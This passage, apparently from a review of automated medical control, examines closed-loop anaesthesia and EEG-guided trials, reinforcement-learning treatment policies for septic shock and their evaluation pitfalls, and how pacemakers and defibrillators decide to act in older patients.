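Anaesthetists in both groups controlled vasopressors and the muscle relaxant by hand, and aimed to keep mean arterial pressure above 60 mmHg. In the automated group, the anaesthetist chose the fluid controller's targets and could give or halt a dose of fluid, add fluid outside the loop if the patient bled suddenly, and override the depth controller. The system was therefore supervised on the loop by a specialist in charge of that one patient.

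In all the reported overrides of the depth controller, anaesthetists allowed more drug. They exceeded the ceiling for propofol in 9 patients and for remifentanil in 13, to keep the index between 40 and 60. No patient needed more than one override, so this apparently happened in 22 of the 45 patients. The anaesthetists therefore deserve some of the credit for how well the system controlled the index. A limit that passes the decision to a person is working as it should, but it protects the patient only if that person asks why the usual dose is not enough. For example, muscle activity in the forehead can raise the index of a patient who is already deeply unconscious. More propofol would then be the wrong response and would also lower the blood pressure.

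The three controllers did not communicate with each other, which left any coordination to the anaesthetist. One controller could make another's signal less reliable even while doing its own job correctly. Joosten and colleagues describe one possible conflict. Small breaths protect the lungs, but they also reduce the variation in stroke volume that the fluid controller depends on, so it may have missed mild fluid shortages.

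### A one-point difference

Compared with the manual group, the automated group spent less time with an index below 40 and less time with too little carbon dioxide in the breath. Their median fluid balance (the volume received minus the volume lost) was also lower, at 875 mL against 1,250 mL. They received less propofol and more remifentanil.

Neuropsychologists and a psychiatrist who did not know the patients' groups assessed thinking with the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a 30-point screening test of memory, attention, language, orientation and other abilities. Patients took it before surgery and again three to ten days afterwards, depending on the operation. The median score fell by one point in the manual group and did not change in the automated group (P = 0.033). Three months after surgery, the median was still down one point in the manual group and unchanged in the automated group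 (P = 0.017), although only 74 of the 89 patients who had started the trial took the test then.

This result depends on the method of analysis. The main analysis compared changes in patients' scores. Joosten and colleagues later repeated the comparison with analysis of covariance, which compares scores after surgery while adjusting for each patient's starting score. Statisticians often prefer this method because chance highs and lows in the first test can distort a simple comparison of changes. With this method, the estimated benefit was 0.7 points shortly after surgery (P = 0.14) and 1.1 points at three months (P = 0.056), neither of which was statistically significant.

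The other tests don't support the finding either. Separate tests of verbal memory, working memory and the ability to suppress an automatic response showed no difference between the groups at either time, and questionnaires on recovery and quality of life also showed none. Joosten and colleagues point out that the Montreal test also covers attention, language and spatial skills, which the separate tests did not. The discrepancy could be due to this difference in coverage or to chance.

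Even if the difference is real, a patient may not notice it. Joosten and colleagues had planned the trial around a gap of 2.2 points, an estimate based on ten earlier patients, but found less than half of that. They concede that one point probably makes no detectable difference in daily life, but add that most patients would be unhappy to hear of any lasting decline. The result gives patients little help in deciding whether to ask for automated anaesthesia.

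The design also makes it hard to tell how much of any benefit came from the controllers. Three of the investigators ran every automated case, while colleagues outside the study ran the manual ones. Every patient in the automated group had an arterial catheter and a cardiac output monitor, whereas anaesthetists in the manual group chose their own monitoring and gave fluid as they saw fit. The trial therefore compared automation combined with closer monitoring, a fluid protocol and expert attention with ordinary care. An anaesthetist with the same monitors and protocol might have achieved much of the effect by hand. The trial was also small and took place in a single hospital, and several investigators had financial ties to companies that make such systems.

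Joosten and colleagues say that running all three controllers at once takes practice, and that only the three investigators had mastered it. A hospital that bought the system would have to train its staff to supervise it, and would also have to keep up their manual skills in case it failed.

### Better control of the signal, same outcome

Mahr and colleagues (2021), in *Postoperative Neurocognitive Disorders After Closed-Loop Versus Manual Target Controlled-Infusion*, tested the depth controller more cleanly by automating only propofol and remifentanil, with the same infusion software as in Brussels. Both groups had a bispectral monitor and the same target range, so the main difference was whether a person or the controller adjusted the two drugs.

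Other trials have tested the controller's premise, that avoiding excessively deep anaesthesia protects the brain, with clinicians adjusting the drugs. *Effect of Electroencephalography-Guided Anesthetic Administration on Postoperative Delirium Among Older Adults* (Wildes, Mickle and colleagues, 2019) reports one of these, ENGAGES. It included more than 1,200 older patients at a hospital in St Louis, according to *Multicenter clinical study supports safety of deep general anesthesia* (Wegorzewska, 2024), an article from the investigators' university. Clinicians adjusted the anaesthetic to prevent EEG suppression, but this did not prevent delirium. *Electroencephalography-Guided Anesthesia and Delirium in Older Adults After Cardiac Surgery* (Deschamps, Abdallah and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial of the approach in four Canadian hospitals. A much larger Chinese trial, *Bispectral Index-guided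 Anesthesia for Older Patients Having Noncardiac Surgery* (2025), compared guidance by the index with routine care in which the anaesthetist could not see it.

The table gives the automated or guided group first and the comparison group second.

| | Automated anaesthesia (Mahr and colleagues) | EEG guidance, heart surgery (Deschamps and colleagues) | Index guidance, other surgery (*Bispectral Index-guided Anesthesia for Older Patients Having Noncardiac Surgery*) |
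|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 143 and 61 | 567 and 573 | 3,485 and 3,497 |
| Average age | 66 | 70 | 71 |
| Signal | 84% and 74% of the time in the target range | 4.0 and 11.7 minutes of EEG suppression | Average index of 47 and 46 |
| Outcome | Cognitive disorder in 13% and 16% | Delirium in 18.1% and 18.1% | Death within a year in 10.2% and 10.0% |

Mahr and colleagues' controller kept the index in range for longer and used less propofol, but the difference in cognitive disorders was not statistically significant. The trial could easily have missed a real benefit, since the result is compatible with anything from a 62% lower risk to a 57% higher one. The trial's protocol, *Early post-operative cognitive dysfunction after closed-loop versus manual target controlled-infusion* (Besch, Vettoretti and colleagues, 2018), gave expected rates of cognitive disorders of 26% in the manual group and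 10% in the automated group. The definition of a disorder also changed. In the protocol, it was based on how each patient's decline compared with the normal variation in people of the same age who had not had surgery, but in the final report it was a fall in scores of more than 20% on at least three measures.

The Canadian trial is stronger evidence against the idea. Patients in the guided group received almost a fifth less anaesthetic and spent about a third as long with a suppressed EEG, but delirium was equally common in both groups. A reduction in delirium of up to 4.6 percentage points remains possible, but not a larger one. Lighter anaesthesia also had a drawback, as Wegorzewska reports that almost 60% more patients in the guided group made unwanted movements during surgery.

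We cannot tell from the Chinese trial whether depth of anaesthesia matters, because both groups had almost the same depth. Anaesthetists in those hospitals already kept the index in the recommended range without seeing it. A machine that controls a signal more tightly can add little where routine care is this good.

Some evidence favours lighter anaesthesia. *Shedding Light on Depth*, a meta-analysis, includes a Hong Kong trial of 921 patients in which Chan and co-workers compared anaesthesia guided by the bispectral index with routine care. Delirium developed in 15.6% of the guided group and 24.1% of the routine group. The guided patients also opened their eyes five minutes sooner, which suggests they had less drug in their bodies by the end. In *Effect of Anaesthesia Depth on Postoperative Delirium and Postoperative Cognitive Dysfunction*, Ling, Yang and Lee (2022) pooled 15 trials with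 5,392 patients and found less delirium with lighter anaesthesia. Their search ended before the Canadian and Chinese trials appeared. The studies may disagree because routine anaesthesia was deeper in some hospitals, leaving more room for improvement there. Depth may therefore matter at the extremes, even if adjusting it within the usual range makes little difference.

Even a strong link between EEG suppression and delirium would not prove that one causes the other. A vulnerable brain may respond to an ordinary dose with suppression and may also be prone to delirium, whatever the dose. This invented example shows what would follow. Of 1,000 patients, 300 have vulnerable brains and a 40% risk of delirium, and the other 700 have a 10% risk. Under routine anaesthesia, suppression occurs in 80% of the vulnerable patients and 20% of the others:

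| | Patients | Delirium |
|---|---|---|
| With suppression | 380 | 110 (29%) |
| Without suppression | 620 | 80 (13%) |
| All | 1,000 | 190 (19%) |

If a perfect controller prevented suppression in every patient, 190 people would still develop delirium, because the controller would not make vulnerable patients any less vulnerable. Patients with suppression have more than twice the risk, which could mislead a researcher into concluding that preventing suppression would prevent much of the delirium.

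In *Effect of raw electroencephalogram-guided anesthesia administration on postoperative outcomes in elderly patients*, He, Zhang and colleagues report that delirium was more common in patients with weaker alpha waves at the front of the brain, a rhythm that propofol normally produces. This fits the explanation above. Guiding anaesthesia by the EEG shortened the time patients spent too deeply anaesthetised, but the trial found no significant difference in neurological or other complications. This does not rule out harm from deep anaesthesia, because vulnerability and excess drug could both contribute. Michael Avidan, a senior investigator in the ENGAGES trials, suspects that pain and inflammation from the operation matter more. If he is right, a system that controls only the depth of anaesthesia cannot act on the main causes.

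The index is also only an estimate of how deeply unconscious a patient is. Besch and colleagues excluded the anaesthetic ketamine from their trial because it biases the reading. An anaesthetist who has just given ketamine can allow for that, but the controller will act on the biased reading unless someone enters the drug into the system or switches the controller off.

As with blood-pressure targets, close control is only as useful as the target. The evidence supports letting a controller make the small, frequent adjustments to propofol and remifentanil while an anaesthetist watches, but not telling older patients that the controller will protect their memory or prevent delirium.

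### The patients these trials left out

Few of the Brussels patients would have needed a geriatrician. Their median age was 62 in the manual group and 64 in the automated one. Both groups had a median score of 3 on the Edmonton Frail Scale, which runs from 0 to 17 and on which scores up to 5 mean not frail. The trial admitted only people who lived independently. It excluded those with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease, a previous stroke, an irregular heartbeat, a pacemaker, poor kidney function, a score below 23 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, or an illness that was a constant threat to life.

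Some of these exclusions probably have technical reasons that would also apply in everyday use. When the heartbeat is irregular, the stroke volume varies from beat to beat regardless of the ventilator, so the fluid controller could mistake the irregularity for a need for fluid. Irregular rhythms become common in old age, and a hospital would have to exclude patients with them too or find a different signal for them.

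Joosten and colleagues suggest that frailer patients might have benefited more, but also warn against applying the results to them. A larger benefit is plausible, since frail patients are easier to overdose and more vulnerable to the harm. But they could plausibly benefit less if they have dementia, which slows the EEG and may make the index read low for reasons unrelated to the drugs. A controller responding to that reading would give too little anaesthetic, and the patient might move or even wake during the operation. Only a trial that includes people with dementia can show which effect is larger.

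The other trials leave the same gap. Besch and colleagues' protocol excluded people over 85, people with dementia or Parkinson's disease, and those who lacked legal capacity. It also excluded anyone taking antidepressants or long-term benzodiazepines, both commonly prescribed in old age. The Canadian trial's protocol, *Protocol for the electroencephalography guidance of anesthesia to alleviate geriatric syndromes*, required patients to be competent and to consent for themselves. It excluded people who were blind, illiterate or hard of hearing because they could not take part properly in delirium screening. Poor sight and hearing are risk factors for delirium, so this rule made delirium easier to measure but removed some of the people most likely to develop it.

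Newer trials also exclude people with dementia. *The effect of bispectral index-controlled sedation on postoperative cognitive health*, a Lithuanian trial published in 2026, tested sedation during knee replacement in patients aged 65 or over. It excluded anyone with a diagnosed cognitive disorder or a low score on a screening test. *Remimazolam versus propofol for elderly patients undergoing laparoscopic gastrointestinal surgery*, also from 2026, compared two anaesthetic drugs, with delirium as the main outcome. It allowed legal representatives to consent for patients, which removes one common obstacle to including people with dementia, but it still excluded them and anyone over 80.

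To include these patients, trials would have to accept consent from surrogates and give assessors ways to recognise delirium in someone who already has dementia or cannot hear the questions. Relatives and carers could report whether the patient was thinking, walking and managing daily tasks as before. An anaesthetist who uses the controllers today for a frail 88-year-old with dementia has no evidence from such trials, and must judge for that patient whether the index can be trusted and whether the standard dose limits are safe.

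## Treatment rules learned from records in septic shock

The controllers described so far work towards a number that a person has chosen. For septic shock, researchers have tried the more ambitious approach of having software learn the treatment itself from the records of earlier patients. They use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm looks for the sequence of actions that earns the highest total reward. A chess program can do this by playing millions of games against itself, but researchers can't let a program experiment on people in shock, so it has to learn from what doctors have already done.

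Learned treatment rules are attractive because doctors still don't know how best to treat sepsis. They disagree about how much fluid to give, when to start a vasopressor and how to balance the two. A fast controller that restores blood pressure doesn't resolve any of these questions, as the paper on the best-known learned policy points out.

### From records to a dosing rule

That policy is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They built it from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States. The patients' average age was about 65.

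The developers cut each patient's record into four-hour steps and described each step with 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm grouped similar descriptions into 750 patient "states". Each state had 25 possible actions, which combined five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of vasopressor. Each record ended with a reward of plus 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

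The algorithm gives each action *a* in each state *s* a value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · [*R*(*s*′) + *γ* · *V*(*s*′)]

The sum runs over every state *s*′ that could come next. *T* is the probability of reaching that state, which the developers estimated from how often it happened in the records. *R* is the reward for reaching it, *V* is the value of continuing from there, and *γ* is a discount factor of 0.99, which makes later rewards count slightly less. The policy picks the action with the highest *Q*.

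In an invented example, 100 patients passed through one state. Doctors gave 60 of them more fluid, and half improved. They gave the other 40 more vasopressor, and 70% improved. If the improved state is worth 80 points and the worse one 20, fluid scores 0.99 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20) = 49.5. The vasopressor scores 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20) = 61.4, so the policy is to give the vasopressor. This comparison assumes the two groups were alike. If doctors gave fluid mainly to patients who looked sicker in ways nobody recorded, the vasopressor may appear better only because healthier patients received it.

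Overall, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Patients in the test data received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the AI Clinician's recommendations. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

The developers also had to estimate how patients would fare under the policy, using only records of patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. A common method, importance sampling, gives most weight to the patients whose treatment happened to resemble what the policy would have done. The weight for one patient is

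*w* = ∏ₜ [*π*₁(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *π*₀(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)]

Here *π*₁ is the probability that the new policy would choose the action the patient received at step *t*, and *π*₀ is the probability that doctors would choose it. The symbol ∏ means the ratios for all steps are multiplied together. In the weighted version of the method, the policy's estimated value is the average of the patients' rewards, each counted in proportion to its weight.

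If the policy always chooses the same action in a given state, a patient's weight is zero if the doctors departed from the policy even once. Suppose doctors chose the policy's action with probability 0.2 at each of 10 steps. The chance that a patient's treatment matched the policy throughout is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. Among 79,073 admissions, we would expect 0.008 such patients. Records in the AI Clinician's data averaged about 14 steps, which would make the chance about 1 in 6 billion.

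To avoid discarding almost every patient, the developers softened the policy for the evaluation, so that it gave its recommended action a 99% probability and spread the remaining 1% over the others. Every patient then has some weight, but the weights are so unequal that the estimate still depends on a handful of patients. In the same example, with the 1% spread evenly over 24 other actions, one patient whose treatment matched the policy throughout counts as much as about 2,400 patients whose treatment departed from it once.

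Real treatment steps are not independent. A patient who is doing well needs no vasopressor at any step, so the doctors' choices may match the policy every time. More patients are therefore treated according to a policy from start to finish than the multiplication implies, but they may be mostly the less sick ones, who would have survived anyway.

Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment, an absurd result for septic patients. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that scoring a no-drug policy with this method discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that the AI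 Clinician does not benefit in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

The reply rules out the extreme case, in which the policy scores well by withholding drugs. According to the reply, however, the method can also mistake healthier patients for better treatment. This error can still raise the score of a policy that recommends drugs, though by less. The size of the estimated benefit is another reason for doubt. The median values were 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the policy. If survival scores 100 and death scores −100, these values correspond to mortality of about 22% and 8%, ignoring the discount. Yet the developers noted that attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

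Other parts of the reply are stronger. Jeter and colleagues had built their own model from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluid and vasopressors, so their results don't show how the AI Clinician itself behaves. The developers had also barred it from recommending doses that doctors almost never gave. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the patients had received the recommended action, but in the other 237 the policy recommended an action that few doctors had tried, so the records contain little evidence of its effects.

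Komorowski and colleagues also used their model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' usual treatment. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. The fit is excellent, but predicting mortality under the treatment the model learned from is easier than predicting it under a different one.

Timing errors can make a learned policy look better than it is. The AI Clinician's data listed each laboratory result at the time the sample was taken, so the policy could use some results before doctors had them. Emory University's *Time for an AI checkup* (2026) describes another timing error, which Shengpu Tang and co-workers found in most studies of reinforcement learning for sepsis over the past decade, including their own. The studies' data preparation shifted events slightly in time, so the algorithm sometimes used a later event to predict an earlier one. This can happen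 if a researcher averages blood pressure over a four-hour window and treats the average as the reason for a drug that the patient received early in that window.

If the test data contain the same shift, testing does not reveal the error. In Tang's simulations, policies with the error recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of the patient states and did not change mortality. Correcting the error reduced simulated mortality by 8–10%. This result is encouraging for the method, but no patient has yet received treatment based on a corrected policy.

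### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first and may add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, but guidelines give little direction on when. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied this narrower question in the OVISS study, reported in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. They used the records of 3,608 patients in five California hospitals to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin, then tested it mainly on 10,217 patients (median age 67) from 227 other US hospitals. Each hour, for up to five days, the rule either recommended starting vasopressin or did not. Because there are only two possible actions, the records cover them far better than the AI Clinician's records covered its 25.

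| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose at that point, micrograms per kg per minute | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Organ failure score at that point (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |

All figures except the percentages are medians. The largest difference is that the rule would give vasopressin to almost three times as many patients as doctors did. Even where doctors and the rule both favoured vasopressin at some point, the hour matched in only 14% of cases.

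When doctors' decisions matched the rule, patients had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) after adjustment for recorded differences. They also needed kidney replacement therapy less often. Estimates from importance sampling favoured the rule in the external hospitals but were too uncertain to show a benefit in the 628 California patients set aside for testing.

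The study still compares patients whose doctors chose their treatment. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor who starts vasopressin early may also watch the patient more closely. The data lacked the source of the infection and when surgeons or antibiotics brought it under control. The investigators calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it had an association of about 1.46 with both mortality and agreement with the rule, which is a modest association for intensive care.

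The finding also lost statistical significance when the investigators used two-hour steps, weighted every part of the reward equally or discounted later rewards more heavily. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensivist Natalie Achamallah says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. *ABC's of AI*, a guide to reading such studies, notes that randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest a much smaller effect on mortality, if any (relative risk 0.95, interval 0.87 to 1.04).

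A randomised trial has since tested the general idea of starting vasopressin sooner. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switched every month between two strategies. Nurses started vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 micrograms per kg per minute under one strategy and 0.4 under the other. Doctors could depart from either strategy for an individual patient.

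HealthDay's *Initiating Vasopressin at Lower Threshold Does Not Reduce Septic Shock Mortality* (2026) reports that the trial included 3,959 patients. Among those whose treatment the strategy was most likely to affect, 68.0% received vasopressin under the lower threshold and 42.7% under the higher one. The median dose of other vasopressors before vasopressin was 0.14 and 0.34, respectively, a difference at least as large as that between the OVISS rule and the doctors. Within 28 days, 31.8% of patients had died under the lower threshold and 33.0% under the higher one, and the researchers concluded that starting vasopressin earlier did not reduce mortality.

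VASSPR is evidence against reading OVISS as a reason to start vasopressin earlier in general. It did not test the OVISS rule, which weighs several variables and might pick out the patients who benefit, and it produced a smaller difference in the number of patients treated. The case for the learned rule therefore depends on its ability to choose the right patients, which needs to be tested in its own trial.

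No randomised trial of a learned dosing policy for sepsis appears to have reported results yet. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study of the AI Clinician, sponsored by Imperial College London, with 15 planned participants. That may be enough to find practical problems with the software, but it is too few to measure its effect on patients. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* lists a Cleveland Clinic pilot in which 300 patients are to be randomised through prompts in the electronic record. The pilot tests timing based on norepinephrine dose, as VASSPR did, but a hospital could build a trial of a learned policy into routine care in the same way.

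### What the reward leaves out

A learned policy is optimized for whatever its developers chose to reward. Jeter and colleagues argued for paying more attention to short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that improving such readings can worsen long-term survival, and that they had rewarded survival at 90 days because it is what matters to patients. In OPTPRESS, older patients with a higher pressure target died more often, which supports Komorowski and colleagues' distrust of blood pressure as a goal.

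Kalimouttou and colleagues rewarded their algorithm for a mixture of hospital survival, blood pressure, blood lactate, organ function and a lower norepinephrine dose. This gives the algorithm feedback every hour instead of once per patient. But vasopressin raises blood pressure and reduces the need for norepinephrine almost by definition. The algorithm can therefore be rewarded for starting vasopressin even if the patient is no more likely to recover, which may partly explain why the learned rule recommends the drug for 87% of patients.

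Survival is a better goal than a blood pressure reading, and hospitals record it reliably. But many older patients also care about whether they will live at home, recognise their family and manage without constant help. The OVISS data contained nothing about survivors' cognition or daily functioning. An invented example with two treatments for an 86-year-old shows how much the omission can matter:

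| Outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Alive and independent | 20% | 35% |
| Alive but needing full-time care | 40% | 15% |
| Dead | 40% | 50% |

With the AI Clinician's reward, treatment A scores 60 − 40 = 20 points and treatment B scores 50 − 50 = 0, so the policy recommends A. Suppose instead that only independent survival earns 100 points, death still loses 100, and survival with full-time care earns some number in between. The policy then recommends B if that number is below 20 and A if it is above 20. Hospital data cannot determine this number, because patients disagree about it. One patient may accept any degree of dependence for more time with a spouse, while another may consider dependence worse than death.

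Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, derive the reward from clinical notes to give treatment a richer goal. They find that structured data often miss important aspects of how a patient is doing. Notes may mention confusion or a failed attempt to stand, but they record what staff thought worth writing down and may omit the patient's own priorities.

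Another option is to count the days a patient spends alive and out of hospital. Critical Care Reviews describes ARISE FLUIDS, a randomised trial that used this measure to compare more fluid with earlier vasopressors in early septic shock. The measure captures more than survival but can hide a difference in deaths. A clinician on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal, commenting on what appears to be the same trial, objects that mortality was higher with early vasopressors, though not significantly. The measure may also count a patient discharged to a nursing home, rather than home, as a success.

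Even when survival is the right goal, decisions to limit treatment distort what the algorithm learns. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded state. Doctors treat 80 of them fully, including with a vasopressor, and 24 die. The other 20 have declined intensive treatment, so they receive no vasopressor, and 18 die. The records show 30% mortality with the drug and 90% without it. If the data omit patients' wishes, the algorithm will greatly overestimate the drug's benefit and recommend it even for patients who have refused it.

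To reduce this risk, the AI Clinician's developers tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. They excluded anyone who had received vasopressors, was no longer receiving them when data collection ended, and died within the following 24 hours. This rule catches many deliberate withdrawals, but it misses patients who refused vasopressors from the start and those whose doctors agreed on a maximum dose and kept to it. Such agreements are more common in old age, so the remaining errors would probably affect the oldest patients most.

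OVISS lists age, other illnesses and organ function among its baseline variables, but not agreed limits on treatment. If a doctor withheld vasopressin from a dying patient who wanted only comfort, the study could count this as a death after a decision that disagreed with the rule, which would make the rule look better than it is. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared patients under 65 with those 65 and over, but that comparison would not reveal the problem because the older group includes both robust 66-year-olds and frail 90-year-olds.

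### From advice to control

The AI Clinician's developers intended it to advise doctors and never proposed connecting it to a pump. They called it "nowhere near ready" for closed-loop use and conceded that its four-hour time steps are quite coarse. Blood pressure can collapse in minutes, so even a policy that chose the right doses on average would need a fast controller beneath it and someone close by.

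Running a policy silently before it advises anyone, as described earlier, would show whether it works with only the information available at the time and how often it recommends doses that doctors rarely give to very old or frail patients.

Showing whether the advice improves patients' outcomes requires a randomised trial. Hospitals could alternate between using and not using the policy, as in VASSPR. Detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 30% with the usual 80% power would take about 3,800 patients per group, and more if the trial randomises hospitals instead of individuals. The trial should include people with dementia and those with agreed limits on treatment. Besides deaths, it should record independence, cognition and whether the treatment respected the patient's wishes.

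A trial of treatment advice measures doctors and software together. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an experiment with critical care physicians, compares how often they chose the best treatment with how often they would have chosen it by always following the advice. The same comparison matters at the bedside. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 recommendations and doctors reject 50, of which 10 would have caused serious harm. A trial of the advice would not record that harm because the doctors prevented it, but a machine acting alone would cause it. Investigators should therefore log every rejected recommendation and have independent specialists judge it without knowing whether the doctor or the software proposed each treatment.

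If few rejections of the policy's advice turned out to matter, a second trial could compare letting it advise with letting it control treatment. The policy might start with small changes to the dose of a drug the patient is already receiving, up to a maximum that a doctor has set. Starting a new vasopressor should still require a doctor's approval, because for a frail patient that may be when someone has to ask whether more intensive treatment is wanted. Any retrained version would need testing again, since new data can change its recommendations in states where the old version was safe.

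## Pacemakers and defibrillators, and the decision to switch them off

Doctors have delegated control of the heartbeat to machines for decades. Surgeons implanted the first pacemaker in 1958, and in Germany alone about 75,000 people a year now receive one, around two-thirds of them aged 70 or over, according to *Patients’ Perspective on Termination of Pacemaker Therapy*. Most of these devices follow fixed rules and do not learn. A clinician chooses the settings, and the device then runs by itself for years, even if the patient develops dementia or begins to die of something else.

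### How the devices decide when to act

A pacemaker consists of a battery and a small computer under the skin of the chest, with one or more wires, called leads, running into the heart. Electrodes on the leads detect the voltage the heart muscle produces at each beat. If a clinician sets the minimum rate to 60 beats a minute, or one every 1,000 milliseconds, each natural beat restarts a timer of that length. The pacemaker does nothing if the next beat comes after 900 milliseconds, but if 1,000 milliseconds pass without a beat, it sends a small electrical pulse down the lead and the muscle contracts.

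Many pacemakers have one lead in an upper chamber of the heart (an atrium) and another in a lower chamber (a ventricle). Having both leads helps in heart block, in which signals from the atria fail to reach the ventricles. The pacemaker detects a beat in the atrium, waits a fraction of a second, and paces the ventricle if no beat has followed. Some models also pace faster when a sensor detects that the patient is moving. Patients whose hearts have no adequate rhythm of their own are pacemaker-dependent, and dependence can come and go over the years.

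An implantable defibrillator treats rhythms so fast that the heart pumps too little blood, and most models can also pace a slow heart. Some patients receive one after surviving a dangerous rhythm, which doctors call secondary prevention. Others have never had one but are at high risk, usually because of a weak heart, and for them the device is primary prevention. Stringer, MacLeod and colleagues (2025), in *Implantable cardiac defibrillator outcomes in octogenarians*, list the standard secondary-prevention settings at a Canadian hospital:

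| Beats per minute | Response |
|---|---|
| 130–150 | Record the rhythm |
| 150–188 | Three bursts of fast pacing, then a longer, accelerating burst, then up to four shocks |
| Above 188 | Fast pacing while the device charges, then shocks |

At 170 beats a minute, for example, beats come 353 milliseconds apart. The device sends eight pulses at 88% of that interval, or one every 311 milliseconds. Because the pulses arrive slightly early, they can interrupt the electrical circuit that sustains the rhythm, usually without pain. If the pacing fails, the device delivers a 35-joule shock.

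The device waits before treating a fast rhythm because many stop by themselves. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describes a trial of different settings, one of which delayed treatment for 60 seconds at 170 to 199 beats a minute but only 12 seconds at 200 to 249.

Waiting for a person to approve each shock would take too long. In ventricular fibrillation, the most dangerous of these rhythms, the heart quivers without pumping and the patient loses consciousness within seconds. A clinician would have to receive and interpret the recording, then reply, while the brain went without oxygen. Home monitors can send recordings to a clinic, but staff usually read them after the event. People therefore control the defibrillator by choosing its settings in advance and checking afterwards whether each shock was justified. At the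 bedside, they can suspend the shocks by placing a magnet over the device, although *Management of patients with an electrical storm or clustered ventricular arrhythmias* cautions that this feature varies by manufacturer and model.

### Wrong shocks and competing causes of death

A defibrillator can shock a patient who doesn't need it. The usual cause is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the upper chambers common in old age. This rhythm can drive the ventricles fast enough to meet the device's criteria without being immediately dangerous. A damaged lead can also produce electrical noise that the device counts as heartbeats. The same consensus statement shows a recording in which such noise triggered a shock that started ventricular fibrillation.

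Three recent studies give rates for patients of different ages. Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues (2024) followed patients in Copenhagen (*Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*). Lewenhardt, Kreimer and colleagues (2023) studied patients at a hospital in Bochum, Germany (*Benefit of primary and secondary prophylactic implantable cardioverter defibrillator in elderly patients*). Stringer and colleagues included only people aged 80 or over.

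| | Frodi and colleagues | Lewenhardt and colleagues | Stringer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients followed | 2,998 | 422 | 106 |
| Mean age | 62 | 67 | 83 |
| Average follow-up, years | 4.3 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Appropriate shock | 12% | 14% (first treatment only) | 17% |
| Inappropriate shock | 2.7% | 7% | 1% |

The low rate of inappropriate shocks in the oldest group is reassuring, especially since half of the Canadian patients had atrial fibrillation. But that rate represents one patient, and the hospital had no device data for 37 of the 143 people it treated. Newer designs that keep the lead outside the heart and veins have higher rates. *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports inappropriate shocks in 7.1% of patients within a year.

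Better rules can reduce these errors. Guidelines on programming defibrillators changed in 2015. Among the Copenhagen patients who received a device before then, about one in 36 had an inappropriate shock within four years, compared with one in 86 of those who received it later. Appropriate shocks also fell, from one patient in eight to one in 15. Better heart medicines may explain part of this fall, and some of the earlier shocks may have treated rhythms that would have stopped on their own.

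Even a defibrillator that makes no mistakes may do little for a very old patient. In Bochum, none of the 21 patients over 80 with a primary-prevention device received appropriate treatment (a shock or fast pacing) from it. Three of the 14 patients over 80 who had already survived a dangerous rhythm did. The first result is compatible with a true rate as high as about 13%, and in Canada nine of 50 primary-prevention patients aged 80 or over received some treatment. Neither study had a comparison group without defibrillators, so neither shows how many of these treatments saved a life.

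Randomised trials are more informative but include few very old people. Stringer and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of five trials in which defibrillators still reduced mortality after the age of 75, although less than 3% of the participants were over 80. The later DANISH trial tested primary prevention in patients whose heart failure did not come from coronary disease. *Risk factors for non-benefit of implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapy* reports that the device halved sudden cardiac death but did not significantly reduce deaths overall. Patients under 68 lived longer with it, but after ten years there was no difference in mortality among those over 70. A trial designed to settle the question in US veterans over 70 stopped after recruiting 11% of its target.

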